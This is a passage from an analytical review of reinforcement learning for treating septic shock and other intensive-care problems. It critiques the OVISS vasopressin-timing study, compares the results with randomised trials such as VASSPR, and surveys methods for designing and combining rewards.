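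The researchers trained the rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. Every hour, for up to 120 hours after shock began, the algorithm chose whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined death in hospital with changes in lactate, MAP, SOFA and the norepinephrine dose, with weights fixed in advance. The discount factor was 0.99 per hour. They then evaluated the rule on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from elsewhere.

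| External records | Patients | Died in hospital | Doctors started vasopressin | Rule advised it | Norepinephrine when doctors started (µg/kg/min) | Norepinephrine when the rule would start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, one hospital | 3,056 | 38% | 47% | 87% | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 208 US hospitals | 910 | 28% | 20% | 89% | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Pittsburgh system, 18 hospitals | 6,251 | 43% | 24% | 87% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
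| All | 10,217 | 41% | 31% | 87% | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The doses are medians, and they differ partly because the rule would treat thousands of milder cases in which doctors never used vasopressin.

The rule would raise the share of patients who get the drug from about three in ten to almost nine in ten. The difference in timing looks smaller. The median start was four hours after the onset of shock under the rule and five under the doctors, although in Boston the rule's median was an hour later than the doctors'.

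Few patients were treated as the rule advises, as the published counts show if all of them refer to the external records.

| | Doctors started vasopressin | Doctors never did | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule advised it | 2,362 | 6,522 | 8,884 |
| Rule never advised it | 824 | 509 | 1,333 |
| Total | 3,186 | 7,031 | 10,217 |

Doctors started the drug in the hour the rule advised for 338 of the 2,362 patients in the first cell. Adding the 509 patients for whom the rule did not advise the drug and doctors did not give it makes 847, or 8%, whose care matched the rule from start to finish. If the evaluation applied the rule strictly, all other patients had a weight of zero. Researchers often add some randomness to a rule to avoid this, but then they are evaluating a slightly different policy. The article reports bootstrap intervals but no effective sample size.

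### Thirty-one points of what?

The rule's return, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). The researchers also evaluated each part of the reward separately.

| Part of the reward | Advantage of the rule (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Norepinephrine dose | 35 (26 to 49) |
| MAP | 32 (29 to 36) |
| Death in hospital | 29 (27 to 34) |
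| SOFA | 28 (21 to 37) |
| Lactate | 25 (22 to 27) |
| Whole reward | 31 (15 to 52) |

The two largest advantages are in the measurements that vasopressin changes directly. It raises MAP, and nurses can then turn down the norepinephrine. Suppose a patient has a MAP of 63 on a norepinephrine dose of 0.12, and after she starts vasopressin, her MAP is 68 and her norepinephrine dose is 0.08. Both changes earn reward. Her SOFA score also earns reward by improving a point, because norepinephrine has dropped below 0.1 and the original SOFA table doesn't list vasopressin. Because of how the reward is defined, vasopressin can improve three of its five parts without changing her chance of survival.

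That leaves lactate and death. An advantage of 29 points on death is hard to interpret, because the article leaves the coefficients to a supplement and doesn't convert points into deaths. Murray and colleagues, discussing a vasopressin study of this kind, give a penalty of 20 points for a death. If OVISS used that penalty, preventing every death in the external cohorts would gain only about 8 points per patient, so the 29 points would have to be in some other unit.

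The interval for the whole reward is also puzzling. If the reward were a sum of the five parts with positive weights, scored on the same patients, its interval should not be much wider than the widest of theirs. The overall figure and the parts may come from different groups of patients. In the 628 held-out patients from California, the advantage was 15 points with an interval from −48 to 129, so the rule could be much worse than the doctors.

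### How firm is the link with survival?

Besides using the return, Kalimouttou and colleagues compared hours in which doctors did what the rule advised with hours in which they didn't, after weighting patients to balance recorded differences between the groups. Agreement with the rule was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). If following the rule for a whole stay caused that reduction in odds, mortality would fall from 41% to about 36%.

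That result depends on the design choices. The association with mortality was no longer statistically significant when the researchers gave all five parts of the reward equal weight, or when they used two-hour steps. The estimates may only have become less precise, so this doesn't prove that the association disappeared. But nobody knows the right coefficients for lactate and norepinephrine, so a benefit that is clear only under one set of them is hard to rely on.

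The most interesting of these checks lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95. The rule's advantage over clinicians in return stayed about the same, but the evidence of any survival benefit was much weaker, with an odds ratio for death of 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11). With hourly steps, a factor of 0.99 gives a death two days away 62% of its full weight, whereas 0.95 gives it 9%. The rule learned with 0.95 is therefore optimized mostly for the next day's measurements.

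The researchers also asked how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain their result, using a measure called the *E-value*. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, the odds ratio is first converted to an approximate risk ratio by taking its square root. Turned round so that it is above 1, this gives $RR=\sqrt{1/0.81}\approx1.11$, and

$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}\approx1.46$$

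A hidden factor that was 46% more common in one group than the other, and that raised the risk of death by 46%, could account for the whole association. A weaker factor, with both figures at about 27%, would be enough to move the upper end of the confidence interval to 1.

Kalimouttou and colleagues name the source of the infection as one such factor, along with how soon doctors dealt with it, for example by draining an abscess. Decisions to limit treatment may be another. The researchers also say that early vasopressin may be a sign of a more vigilant team, which would do other things better too.

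Two further checks were meant to reveal confounding. In one, the researchers confirmed that agreement with the rule didn't predict whether patients died in an odd- or even-numbered hour. Sicker patients are no more likely to die in an odd hour than an even one, so this check would miss confounding by unmeasured severity, though it could catch a programming error.

The other check examined a blanket policy of starting vasopressin two hours after shock began. Agreement with this policy had no clear association with mortality (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). This suggests that any benefit of the OVISS rule comes from choosing the right moment for each patient rather than from starting early in general. *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, a trade-press article in HospiMedica, similarly reports that outcomes were worse when doctors started even earlier than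 the rule advised.

Agreement with the rule was also associated with far lower odds of needing dialysis (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.46 to 0.49), but not with any difference in ventilator use. Such a large effect on the kidneys would be remarkable for a change in the timing of one drug, so differences between the patients are a more likely explanation.

Lesnick, in a summary for other doctors, finds the study interesting but not a reason to change practice. A clinician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* takes it as evidence that outcomes are better when vasopressin starts earlier and at much lower doses of norepinephrine. A trial can test that reading, which is simpler than the rule itself.

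### An hour's blood pressure and an hour's treatment

The result was sensitive to two-hour steps, and step length has mattered in other work too. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours in sepsis records and found that the ranking of step lengths changed with how they set up the learning. When they used the same estimate of the clinicians' policy throughout, the best and most stable policies came from one-hour and two-hour steps.

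Shengpu Tang of Emory University, working with Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo, has also studied a more basic error in *Off by a beat*, a paper on temporal misalignment in reinforcement learning for sepsis, where a treatment is paired with measurements from the wrong time.

Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure (MAP) is 58 mmHg for the first 15 minutes of an hour. A doctor then starts vasopressin, and the patient's MAP is 70 for the rest of the hour, so the hourly average is 67. If the algorithm pairs that average with the treatment given in the same hour, the doctor appears to have started vasopressin at 67, which looks unnecessary, instead of at 58. Four-hour steps leave even more time for the treatment to alter the measurements that supposedly prompted it.

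This affects any claim to beat clinicians in two ways. The estimate of the clinicians' policy is wrong because it describes doctors reacting to numbers they hadn't yet seen, and importance sampling divides by that estimate in every weight. The learned policy also gets an unfair advantage because it is scored as if the results of a treatment were available before the treatment was chosen. At the bedside it would have only the previous hour's readings. Researchers can avoid the error by pairing each treatment with measurements taken before it. OVISS averages repeated measurements within each hour and records drug doses by the hour, so it matters which hour's average the algorithm uses for each decision.

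*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a simulated trial to examine whether regrouping records into regular time steps makes the resulting policies less safe.

### What the vasopressin trials found

Two earlier trials compared vasopressin with more norepinephrine. VASST, published in 2008, was a double-blind trial of 778 patients already on low doses of norepinephrine (NEJM Clinician). It found no difference in 28-day mortality, organ failure or length of stay (Wiki Journal Club).

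Kalimouttou and colleagues point to a subgroup of VASST with less severe shock, in which vasopressin seemed to do better. The evidence that its effect differed between the subgroups was weak (P = 0.10). VASST was also too small to rule out a benefit as large as OVISS implies. With about 390 patients in each arm and mortality in the high thirties, chance can shift the difference between the arms by seven percentage points either way.

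VANISH (2016) used vasopressin as the first vasopressor. According to 2 Minute Medicine, the trial found no significant difference in 28-day mortality or in days free of kidney failure, though fewer patients on vasopressin received dialysis.

Neither trial tested when to add vasopressin. The Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic trial (VASSPR) was designed to test this. Intermountain Health ran it in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho and published it in *JAMA* in October 2026. Syfrah (2024), which reproduces the registry entry NCT06217562, lists the same design and hospitals.

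The trial randomised hospitals rather than patients. Each hospital recommended one of two strategies for a month, then switched to the other the next month. According to PRECIS-2's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial*, the early strategy was to add vasopressin once the dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, and the late strategy was to wait until it reached 0.4. Doctors were free to depart from either recommendation.

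Between February 2024 and July 2025, 3,959 adults took part, well above the planned 2,050. Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) reports no significant differences between the strategies over 28 days in survival, time since leaving hospital or other measures of recovery. Cardiogenic shock was slightly more common with the early strategy. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) also reports no improvement in mortality or any other outcome. The lead investigator, Ithan Peltan, concludes that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse before adding the drug.

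The trial was probably large enough to detect a general benefit of five lives per hundred patients, provided that most doctors followed the recommendations. If 30% of the patients died, a trial of this size would estimate the difference in mortality to within about three percentage points either way. Randomising hospitals by month would make the estimate slightly less precise. If the recommendations changed when only half the patients received vasopressin, the same benefit would have shrunk to 2.5 points and could have gone undetected.

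An algorithm rewarded for raising MAP or reducing norepinephrine would probably have chosen the early strategy, since adding vasopressin does both. Its score would have risen without any detectable gain in survival.

### What VASSPR does and doesn't test

VASSPR tested two fixed norepinephrine thresholds for starting vasopressin. The OVISS rule uses the time since shock began, the SOFA score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate, among other things, and the norepinephrine dose at which it would start vasopressin varies widely between patients. The middle half of these doses ranges from 0.08 to 0.45, which includes both of the trial's thresholds.

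Trials of fixed thresholds could miss a benefit of tailoring. Suppose early vasopressin prevents four deaths in every hundred patients of one kind and causes four in every hundred of another, and the two kinds are equally common. A trial of early against late treatment would show no overall difference in mortality. A rule that gave early vasopressin only to the first kind would save two more patients in every hundred than either strategy.

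So the trial makes it hard to defend the simpler message that doctors should start vasopressin earlier. It also weakens the case for the OVISS rule without refuting it. The rule differs from current practice mainly by giving more patients vasopressin at lower doses of norepinephrine. If that change doesn't help on average, any benefit has to come entirely from matching the timing to the patient, and the only evidence for this is the association in hospital records.

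Such associations can be misleading, as a small study from November 2026 shows. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) covered 155 patients in an intensive care unit whose protocol called for vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 or more. In hospital, 30.6% of patients whose doctors followed the protocol died, compared with 52.6% of the others. After adjustment for organ failure, ventilation and other factors, departing from the protocol was still associated with about twice the odds of death (odds ratio 2.27, interval 1.08 to 4.85).

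That association is stronger than the one in OVISS, and the "policy" here is a single number that was not learned from data. Yet VASSPR compared a threshold well below 0.25 with one well above it and found no difference in survival. It seems much more likely that the association arises because doctors depart from protocols in patients who are unusual and doing badly than because 0.25 is exactly right and 0.1 and 0.4 are equally bad. de Nadal warns that confounding may explain the result.

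### Learned policies that have treated patients

Outside intensive care, a few learned policies have been used on real patients, mostly people with diabetes. Insulin dosing suits reinforcement learning better than treating septic shock does, because glucose responds within hours, doctors measure it several times a day, and a cautious dose seldom does lasting harm.

The best-known example is RL-DITR, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*. The system learned from hospital patients' records how to adjust insulin, with a reward based on glucose. In blinded comparisons it did better than junior and intermediate-level doctors. The researchers then used it to treat 16 hospital patients. Their average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and none had severe hypoglycaemia.

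The trial shows that doctors can use a learned policy on a ward without obvious harm in 16 closely watched patients. It doesn't show that the policy beats doctors, because every patient in the trial was treated with it. People in hospital with high glucose usually improve once someone adjusts their insulin every day, whoever chooses the dose. The trial's outcome was also the same measurement the system had been trained to improve. Lower glucose is a reasonable aim for these patients, and 8.6 mmol/L is well above the range that did harm in NICE-SUGAR. But the trial was far too small and short to detect a reduction in complications or deaths.

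The REINFORCE trial, which Kalimouttou and colleagues cite, did have a control group. It used reinforcement learning to choose messages encouraging people to take their medicines, and measured how regularly they took them. Unlike the sepsis policies, that system could learn from its own choices during the trial, because a badly chosen message does little harm. Its success is therefore weak evidence that policies learned only from old records would work.

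For sepsis and ventilation, the evidence remains retrospective. The results for VentPilot and OVISS compare past patients whose care agreed with the system to different degrees. The Cleveland Clinic is running a pilot trial in septic shock, but like VASSPR, it doesn't test a learned rule. Software in the electronic record randomises patients to early or standard vasopressin. According to FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*, the pilot is due to enrol about 300 people, and its main aim is to show that the software can produce two groups that start vasopressin at different doses of norepinephrine.

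Software of that kind could make such a trial feasible. If the OVISS rule lowered mortality from 41% to 36%, a trial that randomised individual patients would need about 1,500 in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. VASSPR enrolled more patients than that in total in eighteen months. But doctors would have to follow the rule's advice. If it changed treatment for only half the patients, the difference would halve and the trial would need about four times as many patients.

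## How can the three kinds of reward be combined?

Patients care about survival, while lactate and blood pressure respond to treatment within hours, and doctors' choices can reflect information that isn't in the chart. Researchers who use more than one of these signals usually add them together with fixed weights. Some keep them separate and use each for a different purpose, such as ruling out treatments or limiting how far a policy can depart from current practice.

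### Fixed weights

A fixed-weight reward has the form

$$r = w_1\,r_{\text{mortality}} + w_2\,r_{\text{surrogate}} + w_3\,r_{\text{inferred}}$$

Researchers can combine the three rewards in a weighted sum, though they often leave one out. They choose the weights before training, and the algorithm optimizes the sum as it would any other reward. This works well if the weights are right.

In *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies*, Shirali, Schubert and Alaa (2023) show that giving surrogate rewards too much weight can make the learned policy worse. They used a sepsis simulator in which a program decides whether to give antibiotics, a vasopressor and mechanical ventilation. Discharge earns 100 points and death loses 100, but they hid the outcome of 90% of the simulated courses to imitate the scarcity of outcome data. When they added rewards for better vital signs with a weight of 0.1, the learned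 policy had an average return of 2. With a weight of 1, the return fell to −8, worse than training on the outcome alone.

Researchers can't try several weights on hospital records and keep the best, as they can in a simulator. It also isn't always clear what "best" would mean, because choosing the weights involves two different kinds of question.

If lactate matters only as a means to survival, its weight should reflect how many deaths a treatment prevents for each unit it lowers lactate. Randomised trials could in principle provide that number. It would make no sense to ask patients for it, because it is a matter of fact.

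The weight on disability or discomfort is a value judgement. Suppose that of every 100 patients, treatment A leaves 50 with a good recovery and 30 with severe disability, while 20 die. Treatment B leaves 66 with a good recovery and 8 with severe disability, while 26 die. If a good recovery counts as 1, death as 0 and life with severe disability as $q$, A is worth $50+30q$ and B is worth $66+8q$. The two are equal when $q$ is about 0.73.

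A is the better choice under a mortality reward, which sets $q$ to 1, while B is better under a reward for good recovery alone, which sets $q$ to 0. More records would make the patient counts more accurate but would not determine $q$. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012), in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, argue more generally that what to optimise depends on the aims of the people deciding and can't be determined from data alone.

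The patient seems to have the best claim to choose $q$, since nobody else has to live with the disability. Many patients in intensive care are sedated or confused, so the family often has to say what the patient would have wanted. Doctors can explain what the disability would involve, but that doesn't make their own $q$ the right one. Hospitals have a stronger claim when the choice harms other people, for example when a long stay takes up a bed that someone else needs.

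When the weights are fixed, whoever writes the reward decides how to trade one outcome against another for every patient. In the sedation study, two researchers counted a death as equal to ten entire stays at the highest pain score, and they applied that weighting to every patient in the records.

### Leaving the weights to doctor and patient

An algorithm can instead work out the best treatment for every possible weighting. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2010), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Controlled Trial Analysis*, showed how to do this for two rewards, such as relief from symptoms and freedom from side effects. They combine the two as

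$$r=(1-\delta)\,r_0+\delta\,r_1$$

where $\delta$ (delta) runs from 0, for a patient who cares only about symptoms, to 1, for a patient who cares only about side effects. The scores below come from their example, with the outcomes named for illustration.

| Treatment | Symptom relief | Freedom from side effects | Best when $\delta$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | below 0.43 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.43 to 0.75 |
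| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | above 0.75 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.4 | never |

Each treatment's combined score is a straight line in $\delta$. The score is $0.8-0.6\delta$ for A and $0.5+0.1\delta$ for B, so the lines cross at $\delta = 0.3/0.7$, or about 0.43. D is never best because B is better on both outcomes.

Few patients could state their $\delta$, but they could say how much of one outcome they would trade for another, and the same result can be put in those terms. Moving from A to B gives up 0.3 points of symptom relief for 0.4 points of freedom from side effects, so A is best for anyone who values a point of symptom relief at more than 1.33 points of freedom from side effects. A poster on the method, Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy's *Efficient RL with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Clinical Trial Analysis*, suggests similar wording, recommending one treatment to patients who would trade up to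 7 points of symptom reduction for 1 point of better functioning.

Lizotte and colleagues call this "inverse preference elicitation", because it starts from the treatments and finds the preferences that would justify each one. It also shows when a patient is close to a boundary. Someone with a $\delta$ of 0.42 would do about equally well on A or B, so the choice could depend on cost or convenience.

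When treatment has several stages, the algorithm first finds the best last-stage treatment for every $\delta$. It then moves back a stage, averages over the states patients might reach, and repeats. The number of points at which the recommendation can change grows quickly. In simulated data on 1,290 patients with three treatments and three stages, the function for a first-stage treatment typically had about 3,200 such points, compared with a theoretical limit of about 15 million, and the calculation took around six seconds. The limit grows exponentially with the number of stages, which would be a serious problem for sepsis records with eighteen steps and 25 actions.

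The method assumes that a patient's $\delta$ stays the same throughout, though preferences could change after two weeks on a ventilator. It also misses some reasonable compromises. Suppose a fifth treatment scores 0.6 for symptoms and 0.4 for side effects. No other treatment beats it on both, and it is the only option for a patient who needs at least those scores. Yet no value of $\delta$ makes it the best, because A beats it whenever $\delta$ is below 0.5 and B beats it whenever $\delta$ is above 0.33. All weighted sums have this limitation. *Optimal treatment strategies for prioritized outcomes* (2024) instead starts from outcomes ranked by priority, and applies the idea to a trial on preventing HIV and other sexually transmitted infections.

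The approach suits the trials it was designed for better than it suits septic shock. Those trials assign treatments at random, so sicker patients don't get different drugs, and the patients are usually well enough to discuss side effects. The 2012 paper's worked example is a decision aid for schizophrenia that covers symptoms, weight gain and quality of life.

### Discarding poor treatments before optimising survival

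Shirali and colleagues also start from many possible weightings, but they use them only to discard treatments. Their method has two stages:

1. Learn separate Q-values for survival and for each surrogate. Draw many random weightings, and for each one pick a treatment, with better-scoring treatments more likely. Discard any treatment that no draw picks.
2. Learn a policy from survival alone, choosing only among the treatments that remain.

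The surrogates can therefore only remove a treatment from the list, not change how the second stage values it. In the example above, they would probably remove D and keep the other three.

For sepsis, the team used 20,912 intensive care stays from Boston. In 4,917 of them, the patient died within 90 days. Survival earned +100 and death −100. The surrogates were changes in SOFA and lactate, each measured over one step and over two steps. The table gives values estimated by weighted importance sampling, with standard errors from ten random seeds.

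| Policy | Treatments left, of 25 | Doctors' treatment still available | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | – | – | 51.9 |
| Survival only, same settings | 25 | 100% | 14 ± 18 |
| Survival only, best settings | 25 | 100% | 35 ± 21 |
| Light pruning | 19.7 | 94.7% | 32 ± 12 |
| Moderate pruning | 11.6 | 83.3% | 41 ± 15 |
| Strict pruning | 4.1 | 49.4% | 66 ± 19 |

Without discounting, a value of 66 corresponds to a mortality of 17%, compared with 24% under the doctors, but the 14-point gap in value is smaller than one standard error. Pruning did no better on a second check, which compared mortality between the quarters of cases with the lowest and highest Q-values. The difference was 24.2 percentage points with strict pruning and 24.6 without any.

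The strictest version scored best, but it removed the doctors' actual treatment about half the time. It still kept that treatment far more often than chance, since four treatments picked at random from 25 would include it 16% of the time. Most of the discarded treatments were extreme doses or combinations that Shirali and colleagues call incoherent, such as little fluid with a lot of vasopressor. However, a patient with a failing heart may need exactly that combination.

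A treatment ruled out in the first stage can't be chosen in the second, even if it would save many lives. This matters when the surrogates share a bias. SOFA rises when doctors start norepinephrine, so rewards for a falling SOFA score count against the drug under almost any weighting. Shirali and colleagues showed that their method tolerates considerable random noise in the intermediate rewards, but they tested it on a simulated moon landing. Unlike random noise, the SOFA penalty doesn't average out over many examples, because it applies every time doctors start the drug.

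The method still requires a choice about weights, because someone has to choose the distribution from which the algorithm draws them. In the simulators, that distribution gave each intermediate reward an average weight ten times that of survival, though this comparison doesn't account for the larger values of the survival reward. Results in the sepsis simulator changed little when the team varied the distribution, which is an advantage over fixed weights.

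### Weights under which the records can test the policy

Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, limit the weights themselves. They call a reward *admissible* if the policy it leads to meets two conditions:

$$\frac{1}{\Delta_c}\le\frac{V_w(\pi_c)}{V_w(\pi_w)}\le\Delta_c \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_w^{\text{low}}(\pi_w)\ge(1-\Delta_e)\,V_w(\pi_w)$$

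Here $\pi_w$ is the best policy for the weights $w$, $\pi_c$ is the clinicians' policy, and $V_w^{\text{low}}$ is the lower confidence bound on the return of $\pi_w$. The first condition keeps the return of $\pi_w$ within a factor $\Delta_c$ of the clinicians' return. The second requires the records to support a reasonably precise estimate of the return of $\pi_w$. For ventilation, the team chose thresholds of 1.8 and 0.4. With these thresholds, a policy with an estimated return of 10 needs a lower bound of at least 6, and the clinicians' return must lie between 5.6 and 18.

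A designer proposes weights, and the algorithm tests them. If they fail, it looks for the nearest weights that pass. Prasad and colleagues applied this method to taking patients off ventilators, using 6,883 admissions that ended in successful discharge. Their reward penalized spending more than 48 hours on the ventilator, reinserting the breathing tube, and abnormal vital signs while off the ventilator.

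| Penalty in the proposed reward | Effective sample size before adjustment | Effective sample size after adjustment | Adjusted weights (time, tube, vital signs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the ventilator only | 8 | 14 | 0.72, 0.14, 0.14 |
| Putting the tube back only | 304 | 352 | −0.07, 0.77, 0.16 |
| Abnormal vital signs only | 32 | 37 | 0.15, −0.21, 0.66 |
| All three equally | 16 | 33 | 0.24, 0.51, 0.25 |

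The adjustment always increased the effective sample size, but usually not enough. Out of 3,883 test admissions, a policy trained to shorten ventilation had an effective sample size of 8 patients before the adjustment and 14 after, which is still too few to detect a useful difference in mortality.

Some of the adjusted weights are also hard to defend. In the third row, the weight on putting the tube back is negative, which turns a penalty into a bonus. No doctor would want to reward removing the tube too early. The algorithm produced that reward because it optimizes only for closeness to the proposal and fit with the records.

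Prasad and colleagues found that admissible rewards mostly favoured keeping patients on the ventilator for longer, and suggested that this reflects doctors' past caution. If a hospital wants to change that habit, the method will push it towards a reward that preserves the habit. A reward that fails the admissibility test may still express the right goal, but the failure means that the hospital can't tell from existing records how well a policy with that goal would work. It would need a trial to find out.

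The first condition is also less strict than it looks. It compares ratios of returns, which have to be positive, so in a toy example the team added a constant to all returns. This also brings the ratios closer to 1. For example, returns of 2 and 6 differ by a factor of 3, but after adding 14 to both, they differ by a factor of 1.25.

### Training on physiology and selecting with mortality

*medR* uses deaths to choose between candidate rewards but leaves them out of the reward itself. This is promising because mortality data may be good enough to pick one of twenty candidate rewards, even if they are far too noisy to show which of twenty doses mattered.

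All the candidates have the same structure:

$$r_t=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1},t+1)-\Phi(s_t,t)-\lambda\,C(a_t),\qquad \Phi(s_t,t)=d(t)\sum_f \omega_f\,S_f\,U_f$$

The sum runs over a few measurements $f$ with weights $\omega_f$. The paper describes three "drives", but only the first two are part of the potential $\Phi$:

- **Survival**, $S_f$, scores how close a measurement is to its healthy range. In the printed sample for sepsis, the score for MAP peaks at 75 mm Hg and is 0.88 at 66 and 0.57 at 56.
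- **Confidence**, $U_f$, reduces the credit for old measurements. In the same sample, a six-hour-old reading counts for 37% of a fresh one.
- **Competence**, $C$, is a charge for each dose, with $\lambda$ setting its size.

The factor $d(t)$ shrinks the potential over time, to discourage long stays.

To design the reward, a language model first receives summary statistics for every measurement, including how often it is missing and how strongly it correlates with death and with doses, and picks the most useful ones. The researchers repeat this several times, keep the measurements the model picks often enough, and have clinicians check the list. They instruct the model to avoid measurements that directly reflect treatment, but the sepsis list still includes both MAP and SOFA. The model then writes 20 reward functions in code.

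The researchers use deaths again when they choose the final reward. They give each candidate three scores. The first is the correlation between a patient's total reward and a score for survival plus a stable SOFA. The second is higher if the reward gives less credit to patients with old measurements, and the third is higher if it gives more credit for improvement with small doses. They keep the candidate with the best balance of the three. As printed, "stable" means within two points of the starting SOFA in either direction, so a patient whose SOFA falls from 10 to 4 would get a lower score for recovering.

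This selection uses individual-level evidence. A reward that rises with MAP could get a good first mark because patients with higher blood pressure survive more often, but it would have favoured the OPTPRESS arm with higher mortality.

The printed sepsis sample code shows how badly a reward that leaves out death can go wrong. When the changes in potential are added up, all but the first and last potentials cancel, so a patient's total reward depends on the final potential minus the penalties for treatment. With the sample's time decay and a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, reaching perfect health at hour 72 adds 0.17 points, discounted to the start, while dying at hour 10 with a health score of 0.3 adds 0.23. Two hours on a middling dose of vasopressor subtracts 0.25, more than the whole recovery adds. The printed code is incomplete, so the tested version may differ.

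The team tested the approach on sepsis treatment (7,501 patients in Boston), ventilator settings (2,168 patients from many US hospitals) and the dose of continuous dialysis (857 patients in Amsterdam). The table shows the policies' estimated returns, where higher is better.

| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clinicians) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
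| Mortality | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Surrogates | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Mortality and surrogates | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| *medR*, with GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

The paper concludes that explicitly rewarding stabilisation is more reliable than rewarding the outcome. But the researchers compared the policies by scoring them all with another reward, which a different language model, DeepSeek-R1, had generated, so the scores aren't survival rates. If that reward mainly concerns physiology, as the results suggest, a policy trained on mortality was bound to do worse on it, and its lower score would not show how many patients it would save.

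The finding isn't consistent even on this measure. In dialysis, the policy trained on mortality scores about the same as *medR* and higher than the policy trained on surrogates, though the intervals are very wide. The paper's headline claim that *medR* scores 60% to 77% above clinicians also has no clinical meaning, because percentages of a negative score depend on where the scale's zero is set.

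The other evidence against the mortality reward is that its policy agreed less often with the doctors of patients who survived (25.4% against 27.7% in sepsis). The gap is small, and most survivors would have lived under slightly different doses. The comparison also used death in intensive care, because the researchers argue that an algorithm should be judged only on outcomes within its control. The results therefore don't apply directly to a reward for 90-day survival.

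### Clinicians' behaviour as a limit

Researchers can choose a goal for the policy, such as survival, and use doctors' choices only as a constraint, so that the algorithm selects only from treatments that doctors give reasonably often. Batch-constrained Q-learning, which *medR* used for sepsis and ventilation, allows a treatment only if doctors choose it at least a fraction $\tau$ as often as their most common choice in that state.

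Suppose doctors give four treatments to 50%, 30%, 14% and 6% of similar patients, with estimated survival of 70%, 73%, 71% and 90%. If $\tau$ is 0.2, a treatment needs a share of at least 10%, so the policy excludes the fourth and picks the second. The limit excludes the fourth treatment whether its 90% came from a handful of lucky patients, as with the AI Clinician's rare treatments, or it really is the best.

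This avoids the main problem with inferred rewards, which is that they assume clinicians are optimal, so no policy can score higher than clinicians do. It assumes only that treatments clinicians hardly ever give are risky or impossible to judge. A policy that avoids those treatments can still save more patients than clinicians do.

How tight to make the limit is a matter of judgement, and evaluating policies from records is a biased way to choose it. When Shirali and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.05 to 0.3, the policy's overlap with doctors rose from 36.5% to 42.8% and its estimated value rose from 31 to 51, close to the doctors' 51.9. They warn that weighted importance sampling tends to favour policies close to current practice, so the rise may not reflect better treatment.

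A limit on single decisions also allows courses of treatment that no doctor has ever given. If 30% of doctors would choose a high dose at each step, independently of what came before, a policy could still recommend it eighteen times in a row, though fewer than one course in two billion would include such a run. Including past doses in the state would help, because the algorithm could then check how often doctors continue after a long run of high doses.

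### Reward design as research in its own right

All these methods depend on choices that most papers cover in a few lines. In their 2025 position paper *Reward the Reward Designer*, Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup argue that reward design is the bottleneck for clinical reinforcement learning. They want researchers to benchmark and publish reward functions, and to get credit for them as contributions in their own right.

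Publishing a reward separately would let doctors object to how it weighs one goal against another before anyone trains a policy on it. It might also show how poorly rewards transfer to other patients. The *medR* team wanted to compare its ventilation reward with a published one based on ventilator-free days, but the published reward gave too little feedback in their patients, so they had to use a different one for the comparison.

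Benchmarks will be harder, because a policy's score on its own reward can't show whether the reward is good. A better test would be to compute a proposed reward for the patients in each arm of finished randomised trials and check whether it favours the arm with fewer deaths. A reward that passed every such test could still mislead on a drug that works in a new way, but few published sepsis rewards have been tested even this far.
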